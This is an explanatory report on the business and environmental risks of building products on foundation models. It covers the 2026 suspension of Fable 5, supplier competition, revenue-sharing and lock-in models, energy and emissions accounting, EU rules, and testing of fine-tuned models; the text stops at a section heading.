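Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report.

On June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

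The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and CBS News, in *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, also reported the end of the dispute. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that OpenAI received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

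Fable came back first on Anthropic's own API and products, including the programming tool Claude Code. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds had to wait longer, though Anthropic promised to restore their access as quickly as it could. A firm that buys a closed model through a reseller therefore depends on two companies to get it back.

Anthropic had also changed the service by adding a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless programming requests more often, and the service passed those to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A firm that had tested its product on Fable in early June would have needed to test it again.

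Fable had been on sale for only three days before the order, so few products can have depended on it. A similar order against an older model would have done far more damage. The case also shows that customers may lose access regardless of how they behave or what the developer thinks. Anthropic had to switch Fable off for everyone, even though it found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

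Open weights would have given only partial protection. A government can't delete every copy of a published model, but it can forbid a host to run the model or a firm to use it. A firm with its own copy is therefore better protected against the developer changing its plans than against a change in the law.

Commercial disputes can also end access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a company that makes programming tools. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

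Customers usually lose access to a hosted model because the provider retires it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They get notice, but they still have to find and test a replacement.

Having a tested substitute model reduces all of these risks. If the medical firm has 1,000 test questions of 2,000 tokens each, running them on a second model costs $20 at $10 per million tokens. The firm could afford that every month, though doctors would also have to mark the answers that a program can't.

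### When a supplier becomes a competitor

A developer may also start selling the same kind of product as its customers. Cursor offers Claude among the models in its programming tool, and Anthropic competes with it through Claude Code. Cursor pays Anthropic's price for each token it uses, while Anthropic pays only the cost of running the model. Anthropic's margin is wide enough that it can sell a finished tool for less than a rival would pay for the tokens the tool uses.

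The developer can also give its own products better terms. When Fable returned, subscribers to several of Anthropic's plans could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance at no extra charge until July 7. A company that built a competing product on the API could match this offer only by paying for its users' tokens itself.

A medical firm that uses a closed model could easily end up competing with its supplier for the same hospitals, since both OpenAI and Anthropic launched products for healthcare organisations in January 2026. An open model's developer can compete with the firm too, but it can't win by raising the firm's token price, because the firm can run the weights elsewhere. The firm is better protected by having something the developer lacks, such as hospital data or doctors' trust in its product.

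### Bargaining over the revenue

A developer has a reason to leave its customers some profit, because their work makes the model more valuable. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, analyse this as a game between a developer and a specialist, such as the medical firm:

1. They agree on the share of revenue, δ, that the developer will receive.
2. The developer spends money to bring the model to performance α₀.
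3. The specialist spends money to raise performance to α₁, and they divide the revenue.

If r is the revenue and φ₀ and φ₁ are the two sides' costs, their profits are

- developer: δ × r(α₁) − φ₀(α₀)
- specialist: (1 − δ) × r(α₁) − φ₁(α₁; α₀).

The developer and the firm adapting the model each invest until another dollar of spending would bring in less than a dollar of revenue for them. Giving the developer a larger share of the revenue therefore leads to a better general model but less adaptation.

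Suppose each point of performance brings in $1 million of revenue. Suppose also that reaching a performance of α₀ costs the developer α₀²/12 million dollars, and that raising it by a further x points costs the specialist x²/24 million dollars. The specialist then pays half as much as the developer for the same number of points.

| Developer's share | Revenue | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
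|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6 million | $3 million | $0 |
| 67% | $8 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| 33% | $10 million | $3 million | $4 million |

A developer that could dictate the terms would give the specialist a third of the revenue, because the specialist's extra work would more than make up for it. But it would not cut its own share to 33%, the level that gives the highest combined profit. If the specialist's costs were at least as high as the developer's, such a developer would keep all the revenue.

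When there are several specialists, each takes one of three roles. A contributor adapts the model before selling it, a free-rider sells it unchanged but still gives the developer its share, and an abstainer does not take part. Laufer and colleagues show that the answers to two questions usually determine which role a specialist takes.

| Could it sell the unmodified model at a profit? | Would a little adaptation pay for itself? | What the specialist does |
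|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Contributes |
| Yes | No | Free-rides |
| No | Yes | Contributes if a larger investment would make a profit, otherwise abstains |
| No | No | Abstains |

Suppose the medical firm could earn $1 million from an unmodified model and the developer takes 20%. If approval and sales cost $500,000, the firm makes $300,000 without adapting anything. It becomes a contributor if the first $10,000 of fine-tuning brings in more than $12,500 in extra revenue, since the firm keeps 80%. If hospitals would pay no more for the better version, it free-rides. If approval costs $2 million, the unmodified model loses money, and the firm will enter only if a much better version would sell for enough to cover the loss.

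These rules assume that the specialist's profit has at most one peak as its investment rises. Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist and the developer know each other's costs and that there is only one developer. In practice, most small firms face a fixed price list, and a developer with thousands of customers loses little when one leaves. A firm that can switch to a rival developer has more bargaining power than the specialist has in the model.

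The developer and the firm also make their agreement before either invests. If the developer can raise its price after the firm has paid to adapt the model, the firm has to consider how much of that work it would lose by leaving.

### How experience makes switching costly

According to Anthropic's prospectus, many of its customers can leave at short notice. Leaving is harder for a firm that has spent a year learning how to get good results from Claude. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can change which of two models does better. They also cite a survey of 100 chief information officers in which companies reported that their investments in prompts, safeguards and agents could make switching more expensive.

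Xu and colleagues build this into a two-period model. In the first period, one developer sets a fee and decides how open to be, and a downstream firm adapts the developer's model. In the second, a rival offers an equally capable model at a low fee, and the firm can stay with the original developer or switch. "Openness" here includes documentation, tools and permission to adapt, as well as access to weights.

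The developer's openness makes its own model cheaper to adapt, which encourages the firm to use it and gain experience. But the published information also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt later, because the firm can reuse tools and methods. For example, LlamaFactory, a public program, fine-tunes more than 100 language models.

Let Q be the amount of adaptation that the firm did in the first period, η the developer's openness in that period, and k the strength of learning from experience. In the second period, experience divides the cost of adapting the developer's model by 1 + kQ, while published information divides the cost of adapting the rival's by 1 + η. The two suppliers are otherwise equal, so the firm stays if

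kQ ≥ η.

The developer has three possible strategies. With Harvest, it charges a high fee, opens up fully and accepts that the firm will leave. With Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness enough to make leaving unattractive. With Dominate, it charges a low fee so that the firm uses the model heavily, and the resulting experience keeps the firm from leaving even though the developer is fairly open.

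The table shows one of the paper's examples. The firm earns 5 for each unit of use, the fee can be 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can range from 0 to 1.5. Welfare is the combined profits of both developers and the firm, plus the benefit to users.

| Strategy | Range of k | First-period fee | First-period openness | Model used in the second period | Effect of compulsory full openness on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
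| Harvest | Up to 0.192 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Rival's | None |
| Defend | 0.192–0.237 | 2.5 | 0.32–0.42 | Original developer's | Rises |
| Dominate | 0.237–0.267 | 0.5 | 1.14–1.50 | Original developer's | Rises up to k = 0.257, then falls |

As learning gets stronger, the developer first becomes much less open and later becomes more open again. A downstream firm should be wary of assuming that a low price is generous. The developer may be charging little now because it expects the firm to find leaving too expensive later.

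Xu and colleagues' model can also represent a developer that buys the downstream firm. The merged company adapts its own foundation model more because it no longer charges itself a fee, but they assume that it can't use the rival's. In the same example, the merger would cut welfare by more than half if experience had no value, but would raise it once k passed about 0.18. Most of the harm comes from losing access to the rival's model, so a merged company that could still use other models for some of its work would do less damage.

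### When compulsory openness backfires

Suppose a developer following Dominate charges a low fee to keep the firm, and a law then requires the developer to be fully open. Full openness makes the rival's model so easy to adapt that the firm will leave even if the fee stays low, so the developer switches to Harvest and charges the high fee until the firm leaves.

Under the paper's formulas, at k = 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the firm's first-period adaptation falls by 42%, even though the model is slightly easier to adapt. Second-period adaptation rises by 4% because the firm moves to a rival whose model is now easier to work with. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, which leaves the total 3% lower. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap".

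But in this example, compulsory openness lowers welfare only when k is between 0.257 and 0.267, less than 4% of the range that the model covers, and never by more than about 9%. The gain under Defend is far larger: at k = 0.2, full openness would raise welfare from 56 to 154. Nobody has measured k for real firms, so these figures don't show how common either outcome would be, but they give little support to a general case against openness rules.

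Several assumptions drive the result:

- The two developers' models are equally capable, so the costs of using and adapting them decide which one the firm chooses.
- Full openness always causes the firm to leave, whatever the developer charges in the first period.
- The developer can choose only a high or a low fee, and the rival always charges the low one.
- The firm decides how much to adapt by looking only at its profit in the current period.
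- The firm buys access from the developer and cannot run the weights itself or use another host.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for a law that requires developers to publish their weights. If the medical firm could download the model, the developer could not easily charge it five times as much for access, since other hosts would offer the same weights for less. The trap is more plausible under rules that require a developer to publish documentation and tools but let it keep the weights private.

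The trap also disappears if even a little of the firm's experience is useful with the rival's model. In the same example, Xu and colleagues find no welfare loss once the strength of the learning that carries over exceeds about 0.005, compared with a maximum of 0.267 for learning about the original model. Dominate itself disappears above 0.018. Most firms probably carry over more than that. The medical firm, for example, could take its training data, test questions and document search to another model, although it would have to train a new adapter and rewrite some instructions.

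The loss also goes away if published information helps the developer's own model much more than its rival's, and it can go away if the firm has other costs for each unit of use, such as computing. In a similar example at k = 0.26, compulsory openness lowered welfare without such costs but raised it when they were only 0.25 per unit. If rivals have to pay to enter the market, an openness rule can still do harm when entry is cheap, but in the paper's example it does good at moderate entry costs by letting in a rival that the developer would otherwise have kept out.

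Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how much experience carries over by giving teams with different amounts of practice on one model a new task on that model and on a rival's. The medical firm could try a small version with two engineers, one who knows the current model and one who does not, by asking each to bring a second model up to the same test score and comparing how long they take. If the experienced engineer finishes much sooner, most of what the firm has learned will carry over to the new model. If both take about as long, the firm is more locked in than it appears from its contract, and should find out what moving would cost before it agrees to a minimum spend.

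## Counting energy and emissions and dividing them along the chain

Pretraining the medical firm's base model takes about 4.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity if each chip accounts for 1 kilowatt. Serving the firm's customers takes 39 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. The share of the 4.4 GWh that the firm should count as its own depends mostly on how many others use the model. If 1,000 firms of the same size use it, pretraining adds about 15% to the electricity used to serve each token. If only ten do, pretraining adds about 15 times as much electricity per token as serving uses.

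### How to make the count

A developer or downstream firm can work out its footprint in five steps:

1. Set the boundary: the chips alone, whole servers or the whole data centre, and over what period.
2. List the stages inside it, which may include chip manufacture, experiments, pretraining, adaptation and inference.
3. Measure the electricity that each stage uses, or estimate it from chip-hours.
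4. Convert the electricity into emissions and water, and add a share for making the hardware.
5. Divide the total among the companies involved.

The third and fourth steps use these formulas:

- electricity = chip-hours × power per chip × server overhead × data-centre overhead
- emissions = electricity × carbon intensity of the power supply + emissions from making the hardware
- water = electricity × (litres per kWh for cooling + litres per kWh at the power plants)

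Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking around the AI chips. Data-centre overhead (power usage effectiveness, or PUE) covers cooling and losses in power conversion. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), a study of the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3 models, multiplies chip power by 1.74 for server overhead and by 1.2 for data-centre overhead. A chip that draws 600 watts therefore accounts for about 1.25 kilowatts with both overheads included. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model averaged about 1.35 kilowatts per chip. At that rate the medical firm's base model would need 5.9 GWh, so the round figure of 1 kilowatt per chip is on the low side.

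The table uses a power draw of 1 kilowatt, including all overhead. It calculates emissions and water use at 332 grams of CO₂ and 1.29 litres of water per kWh, the factors for Austin Energy, the Texas utility that supplied electricity for the Olmo 3 training.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Electricity | Emissions | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.4 million | 4.4 GWh | 1,450 tonnes | 5.6 million litres |
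| Fine-tuning, one pass | 44 | 44 kWh | 15 kg | 56 litres |
| Serving for a day | 39 | 39 kWh | 13 kg | 50 litres |
| Serving for two years | 28,400 | 28 MWh | 9.4 tonnes | 37,000 litres |

The table's serving figures use a rate of 10^14 useful FLOP a second, a quarter of the training rate, because generating text is less efficient. They include no idle time. If the firm kept four chips on day and night, they would be idle for 57 of their 96 chip-hours. If each idle chip drew 250 watts, the daily total would rise from 39 to 53 kWh. That wattage is a guess, but Olmo 3 chips that spent three-quarters of their time waiting still drew 130 to 220 watts on average.

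### Experiments and fine-tuning

Developers that publish an energy figure usually give one for the final training run. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, also counted the experiments run during development. They studied earlier OLMo models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters, logged the power use of one server in each run more than once a second, and scaled the result up to all the servers. The 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the final runs used 913 MWh, so development accounted for about a third of the total.

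For Olmo 3 the proportions were very different:

| Olmo 3 | Electricity | Emissions | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.9 GWh | 647 tonnes | 2.5 million litres |
| Experiments and failed runs | 8.3 GWh | 2,757 tonnes | 10.7 million litres |
| Generating training data | 2.0 GWh | 675 tonnes | 2.6 million litres |
| Making the hardware | not counted | 172 tonnes | 0.04 million litres |
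| Total | 12.3 GWh | 4,251 tonnes | 15.9 million litres |

Excluding data generation, experiments used 81% of the chips' energy. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* compares this with about 50% in the earlier study, but that 50% was the ratio of experiments to final runs. As a share of the total, experiments rose from about a third to 81%, a larger increase than the paper's comparison suggests.

Applying the same 1.74 multiplier for the servers around the chips to both projects makes Olmo 3's total emissions about five times those of the earlier one. Without that adjustment, the Olmo 3 total is more than eight times the earlier 493 tonnes, which left out those servers. The figure of 675 tonnes for generating data is rough because the calculation uses the Texas emissions factor for work done on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee.

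Developers ran more experiments because training now has more stages, and they have to tune each one. Reinforcement learning is especially energy-intensive. Finishing the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after the shared stages took 98 MWh, 17 times as much as finishing the ordinary chat version. Generating practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, used most of that energy.

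Commercial developers seem to have similar proportions. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that final runs take 10% to 23% of spending on R&D compute at three companies. If the final run took a fifth of the energy used to develop the medical firm's base model, the total would have been about 22 GWh.

Fine-tuning can use a significant amount of energy in total, even though one run uses very little. Wang, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, pointed out that pretraining takes far more energy per run but that many more people fine-tune, and do it more often. In the medical firm's case, 100,000 single passes of fine-tuning would use as much energy as one pretraining run. But a firm that ran ten trials of three passes each would use 1.3 MWh, and 3,300 such firms would match the pretraining run. That many adaptations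 of one model is plausible for a popular family like Qwen, although many people adapt much smaller models than this one.

### Energy per request

The most detailed figures for a commercial product come from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from the company's own machines as they answered users of the Gemini assistant. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh): 0.14 for AI chips, 0.06 for ordinary processors and memory, 0.02 for spare machines, and 0.02 for cooling and other overhead. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres reduced the figure to 0.10 Wh, so changing what is counted can by itself more than halve the result.

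Elsworth and colleagues calculated the median of 0.24 Wh by ranking the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt and taking the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. This is a fair guide to an ordinary question, but some prompts use much more energy, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would probably greatly underestimate Google's total. The figure also excludes training, and it goes out of date quickly. By the same method, the median prompt used 33 times as much energy a year earlier.

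Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) uses a wider boundary, which starts with hardware manufacturing according to Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025). Carbone 4, a consultancy, carried out the study with support from the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. A 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant caused 1.14 grams of emissions and used 45 millilitres of water, excluding the user's phone or computer.

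Mistral AI also published totals of 20,400 tonnes of emissions and 281 million litres of water for its model Mistral Large 2. It introduces these figures as the footprint of training but then describes them as the result after 18 months of use. Nobody can fairly compare the emissions figure with the 1,450 tonnes for the medical firm's base model without knowing how much of it came from training.

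Newer estimates for short chats are in the same range as Google's. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy for developing the model. IntuitionLabs reports that a 2026 Microsoft Research study estimated a median of 0.31 Wh, rising to about 3.9 Wh for long answers from reasoning models. Each of the medical firm's 2,000-token requests would use 0.78 Wh.

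In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models. The group ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models, then matched closed models other than Google's Gemini to open ones with similar observed performance. It estimates that a typical session with an agent uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model, and that the choice of model can change the energy used for one task more than thirtyfold. Price is an unreliable guide to energy use, because the cheaper model used more energy in about a fifth of comparisons. These estimates are indirect, and they would overstate the energy use of a developer with unusually efficient servers. But the differences between agents and chats, and between models, are so large that a firm building an agent should worry much more about them than about whether a chat uses 0.3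 or 0.6 Wh.

Energy use also depends on how busy the chips are. Morrison and colleagues sent 2,400 requests to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model running on a single chip. The model used 20 times as much energy when the requests arrived at about one a second as when they all arrived at once, because the chip could process many requests together only in the second case. The medical firm could cut its electricity use considerably by summarising discharge letters in large batches overnight.

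### From electricity to carbon and water

The same electricity can have two carbon figures. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grid where the data centre is. A market-based figure uses the emissions of the power the company has contracted to buy, so a company can lower this figure by buying wind power even if its data centre runs partly on gas at night.

In 2024 Google's location-based emissions figure was 345 grams per kWh, and its purchases of carbon-free energy brought the market-based figure down to 94. Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based figure to calculate 0.03 grams per prompt. With the location-based figure, the result would have been about 0.09 grams.

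Market-based accounting gives companies a reason to pay for clean power, and some of that money leads to new wind and solar farms. Location-based figures are better for comparing models or data centres, because they do not depend on who bought which contracts. A company that publishes only one of the two should say which it is. For example, Mistral's published emissions per reply are 38 times Google's per prompt, but Mistral's figure is location-based and Google's is market-based. When both are location-based, Mistral's is about 12 times as high. The remaining gap may come from differences in what each company counts, longer replies or a less efficient model.

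Location alone makes a large difference to emissions. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) gives location-based estimates for a typical request to Kimi K3 on identical hardware, at 0.4 grams in Sweden, 1.6 in Ireland, 2.5 in Germany and 3.2 in Texas. Berget AI sells hosting in Sweden and so benefits from this comparison, but Sweden's grid is much cleaner than Texas's.

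A grid average can also be the wrong choice if a data centre generates its own power. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes on-site gas generation by default, at 640 grams per kWh. Pretraining the medical firm's base model took 4.4 GWh, which would mean emissions of about 2,800 tonnes with that figure, 1,450 tonnes on the Texas grid, and 410 tonnes with Google's market-based figure.

Making the hardware also produces emissions, though nobody outside the industry knows exactly how much. Morrison and colleagues could find no figures from Nvidia for its chips, so they used an older estimate of 3,700 kg for an eight-chip server and spread it over four years of continuous use. That comes to 13 grams per chip-hour, or 57 tonnes for the medical firm's base model, about 4% of its total. If the chips were idle half the time, the manufacturing emissions per hour of use would double.

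Manufacturing accounts for a larger share of emissions when the electricity is cleaner. In Google's figures, hardware and a little fuel burned on site account for 30% of the emissions per prompt with market-based accounting for electricity, and about 11% with location-based accounting. *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026) also finds that manufacturing is a considerable part of projected emissions if the industry expands as planned. Factories emit when they make a chip, but the accounts spread those emissions over the following years, so during a building boom the accounts lag behind what has reached the atmosphere.

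Estimates of water use also depend on what is counted. Data centres evaporate water for cooling, as do many of the power plants that supply them. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt covers only the data centres. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports researchers' criticism that the real figure is far higher with power plants included. At the Texas rate of 1.29 litres per kWh, power plants would add 0.31 millilitres, more than doubling the total. At the 3.10 litres per kWh that Morrison and colleagues use for a data centre in Iowa, they would add 0.74 millilitres.

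They trained a 13-billion-parameter model in Iowa and a 7-billion-parameter one in Texas, and assumed that the cooling at both sites evaporated no water. The larger model took 1.5 times as much electricity but 4.4 times as much water, because the power plants supplying the Iowa site used more water per unit of electricity. A buyer who wants to save water should ask about the local power supply as well as the cooling.

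### Whose electricity it is

Most companies report emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sorts them into three scopes:

- Scope 1 is what the company emits directly, for example from its own gas turbines.
- Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity, heat and cooling that the company buys for its own operations.
- Scope 3 is everything else in its supply chain and in the use of its products.

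The same kWh can fall under Scope 2 for one company and Scope 3 for another. The table assumes that whoever controls the servers and buys their power reports it under Scope 2.

| Electricity for | Cloud owner | Developer | Medical firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on chips the developer rents | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 3, for its share |
| Serving through the developer's API, on chips the developer rents | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
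| Serving open weights on chips the firm rents | Scope 2 | Scope 3, if it counts use by others | Scope 3 |
| Serving open weights on chips the firm owns | None | Scope 3, if it counts use by others | Scope 2 |

Suppose the medical firm owns servers that use 14 MWh a year. If it sold the servers to a cloud owner and rented them back, the emissions from that electricity would move from its Scope 2 to its Scope 3, even though the servers stayed where they were. If the firm published only Scopes 1 and 2, it could then claim to have cut its emissions from AI to zero. If it moved the work to a cloud owner with Google's market-based factor, even its Scope 3 figure would be only 1.3 tonnes a year, compared with 4.9 tonnes at Google's location-based factor.

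A customer that rents servers may still count their power under Scope 2 if a long lease gives it enough control over them. Morrison and colleagues did so for their own training, although other companies ran the data centres. They counted others' use of their models under Scope 3. A developer and a data-centre operator should agree on who reports what, or both could count the same electricity under Scope 2.

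A data centre can also generate its own power on site. Ostrovsky reports that xAI installed gas turbines for its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Emissions from such turbines belong in their operator's Scope 1. Anthropic, which agreed in 2026 to use the whole data centre, would normally count emissions from any turbines that power its work in its own Scope 3.

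Scope 3 overlaps with other companies' accounts by design, since it is meant to show a company the emissions it could influence through its purchases and products. Adding the companies' totals together therefore counts some emissions more than once. If the cloud owner and the developer each report all of the pretraining energy, and the customers report their shares of it, the same 4.4 GWh is counted three times, for a total of about 13 GWh. The companies need a separate rule to divide the energy without double counting.

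### Dividing the pretraining

One such rule divides the pretraining by the tokens that the model processes in its lifetime. Suppose 1,000 firms like the medical firm use the base model for two years, or 730 days. The share for each 1,000 tokens is then

4.4 GWh ÷ (1,000 firms × 100,000 thousand tokens a day × 730 days) ≈ 0.06 Wh.

Serving takes 0.39 Wh per 1,000 tokens, so the total is 0.45 Wh. With only ten firms, the share of pretraining rises to 6 Wh and the total to 6.4 Wh. With 154 firms, the share of pretraining equals the energy used for serving. The firm's own fine-tuning adds only 0.0006 Wh.

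There are at least two simpler rules. One assigns all the electricity to the developer, including what customers use. The other assigns each user only the extra electricity its own work requires (its marginal use) and leaves the electricity for pretraining with the developer. The table compares all three rules over two years.

| Rule | Each firm, if there are 1,000 | Each firm, if there are 10 | Developer, with 1,000 firms | Developer, with 10 firms |
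|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide pretraining by tokens | 33 MWh | 466 MWh | 0 | 0 |
| Charge everything to the developer | 0 | 0 | 32.8 GWh | 4.7 GWh |
| Charge users for marginal use | 28 MWh | 28 MWh | 4.4 GWh | 4.4 GWh |

Dividing by tokens assigns all the electricity to someone, and it shows customers how much electricity a rarely used model takes. But the developer must forecast how many tokens the model will process. A developer that expects 1,000 firms and gets ten will have assigned only 1% of the pretraining electricity by the end of the two years. It must then either revise its customers' old figures or leave 4.3 GWh unassigned. With open weights, even a forecast is hard, because nobody can count the tokens that people process on their own machines.

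The rule can also make growth in electricity use look like a saving. As the number of firms rises from ten to 1,000, the electricity per 1,000 tokens falls from 6.4 to 0.45 Wh, while the total rises from 4.7 to 32.8 GWh. The result also depends heavily on which of the developer's work is counted. If experiments are included, and the final run used a fifth of the developer's total electricity, the pretraining share per 1,000 tokens becomes 30 Wh with ten firms and 0.3 Wh with 1,000.

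Assigning all energy use and emissions to the developer makes sense to the extent that the developer decides how large the model is, how many experiments to run and where to run them. But the developer doesn't decide how carefully its customers use the model. If the medical firm doubled the length of its requests by adding unnecessary instructions, it would roughly double its electricity use but still be assigned none of it.

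Marginal use is the right figure for deciding whether to send one more request, because the request cannot change the pretraining already done. It is less suitable for judging the industry as a whole. Customers also pay for the next model, so their demand leads to more training in the long run. If users reported marginal use and developers reported nothing, the accounts would leave out pretraining.

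Mistral AI proposes that developers publish the total impact of training and the marginal impact of use separately. This is probably the best arrangement, because a reader can combine the two figures with any assumption about how many people use the model. Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh includes a share of development, so a reader cannot work out how it would change if twice as many people used the model. The medical firm could report its 39 kWh a day as its own use, and give its share of pretraining on a second line with the number of tokens it assumed.

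### Developers have become less open

To do any of this, the medical firm needs figures that few developers publish. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025. They counted disclosure as direct if the developer gave energy or emissions, and as indirect if it gave the training compute or released the weights, from which outsiders could make an estimate. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, then fell sharply as models became commercial products. In the first quarter of 2025, the developers of most new models disclosed too little for outsiders to make even an estimate.

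Disclosure was worse for the models people used most. Of the 20 most used models on OpenRouter in May 2025, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure. Models with no disclosure processed 84% of the tokens. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, but the share would probably be even higher among people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

Bad figures spread when good ones are unavailable. Luccioni and colleagues read 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 said a request uses 3 Wh or ten times as much energy as a Google search. They traced this to a remark by Alphabet's chairman, who had no connection with OpenAI, and to a figure for web searches that Google had published in 2009. Similarly, the claim that training a model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes came from a 2019 estimate for an automated search through many possible network designs,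 which takes much more computation than training one typical model of the time. Emissions from training the largest models have since exceeded even that estimate. Meta's figure for its Llama 3 family is 11,390 tonnes, 40 times as much.

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 Wh, but he didn't explain how the figure was calculated or what it covered, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes idle machines or cooling. Measurements like Google's are much more useful, even though they leave out training, because others can check what they cover and adjust them. CLEER's estimates for Gemini, for instance, start from Google's figure for its chips.

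### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to record the model's energy consumption in its technical documentation. A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing it used. It must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities if they ask, but it doesn't have to publish it. The Act's list of what a provider must tell downstream firms about its model does not include energy consumption.

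Free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation requirement unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Training the medical firm's base model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If its developer released it under a suitable open licence, the developer might not have to give anyone an energy figure.

Data centres face separate rules. According to the European Commission, the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive made public reporting mandatory for those with a power demand above 500 kilowatts. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) says a 2024 regulation requires their operators to send information and performance indicators to a European database. The Commission publishes the results in aggregate, so a customer cannot use them to look up one building. If the medical firm ran four chips of its own, they would draw about 4 kilowatts, far below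 the threshold.

Customers should soon be able to compare individual data centres. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* reports that in September 2026 the Commission adopted a scheme that grades larger centres from A to G on energy and water efficiency. Parliament and the member states' Council then had two months to examine it. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) expects the first labels in 2027. The Commission is also considering minimum standards, with a consultation open until December 14, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

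The medical firm could use a label to choose a host, but an A-rated data centre can still run an inefficient model on half-idle chips. To count its own electricity, the firm needs records that neither law provides, so it should ask for them in its contract with the host: chip-hours or measured energy for its own requests, the data centre's PUE and location, both carbon factors, and water use including and excluding power plants. It also needs the developer's figures for the electricity used in pretraining and experiments, and an estimate of the total tokens that all users will process.

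## Checking what an adapted model inherits and what adaptation changes

Fine-tuning a model for one task can change how it behaves on others, so the medical firm can't rely on the developer's safety results once it has trained its own adapter. The product also keeps many of the base model's mistakes, and other products built on the same model probably share them. To check for either problem, the firm needs information from the developer, but developers average only 41 out of 100 in the latest index of what they disclose.

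### What to test before release

A fair test compares the adapted model with the base model and gives both the same instructions, documents and questions. Any consistent difference then comes from the training. The firm should cover:

- **The task itself.** Doctors mark summaries of letters that the model never saw in training, preferably from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. They should count dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose, separately from clumsy wording, because an average can hide them.
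- **General abilities.** Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used three tests that a program can mark: science questions, school mathematics and following instructions. If a model lost more than five points on average and also behaved worse, they treated the bad behaviour as possibly just a loss of ability.
- **Refusals and honesty.** The product should decline dangerous requests but still answer a doctor's question about an overdose. If a letter gives no dose, the summary should not contain one.
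- **Updates.** The firm should keep the whole set of tests and run it again whenever the base model, the number of bits per weight, the instructions or the document search changes. With a hosted model it should also run the tests on a schedule, since the developer can change the filters around the model at any time.

Comparing the base and adapted models' answers question by question makes it possible to detect smaller losses than comparing their total scores. Suppose the base model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the adapted model gets 880. From the totals alone, that gap could easily be due to chance. But if the adapted model got 40 questions wrong that the base model got right, and only 20 right that the base model got wrong, chance would produce such an uneven split only about 1% of the time.

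Rare errors are harder to rule out. If 1,000 summaries contain no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since the usual 95% upper confidence limit is about three divided by the number of tests. At that rate, 50,000 requests a day could produce up to 150 dangerous errors. So the firm also needs checks inside the product, such as a program that compares every dose in a summary with the original letter.

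### Which of the developer's results still hold

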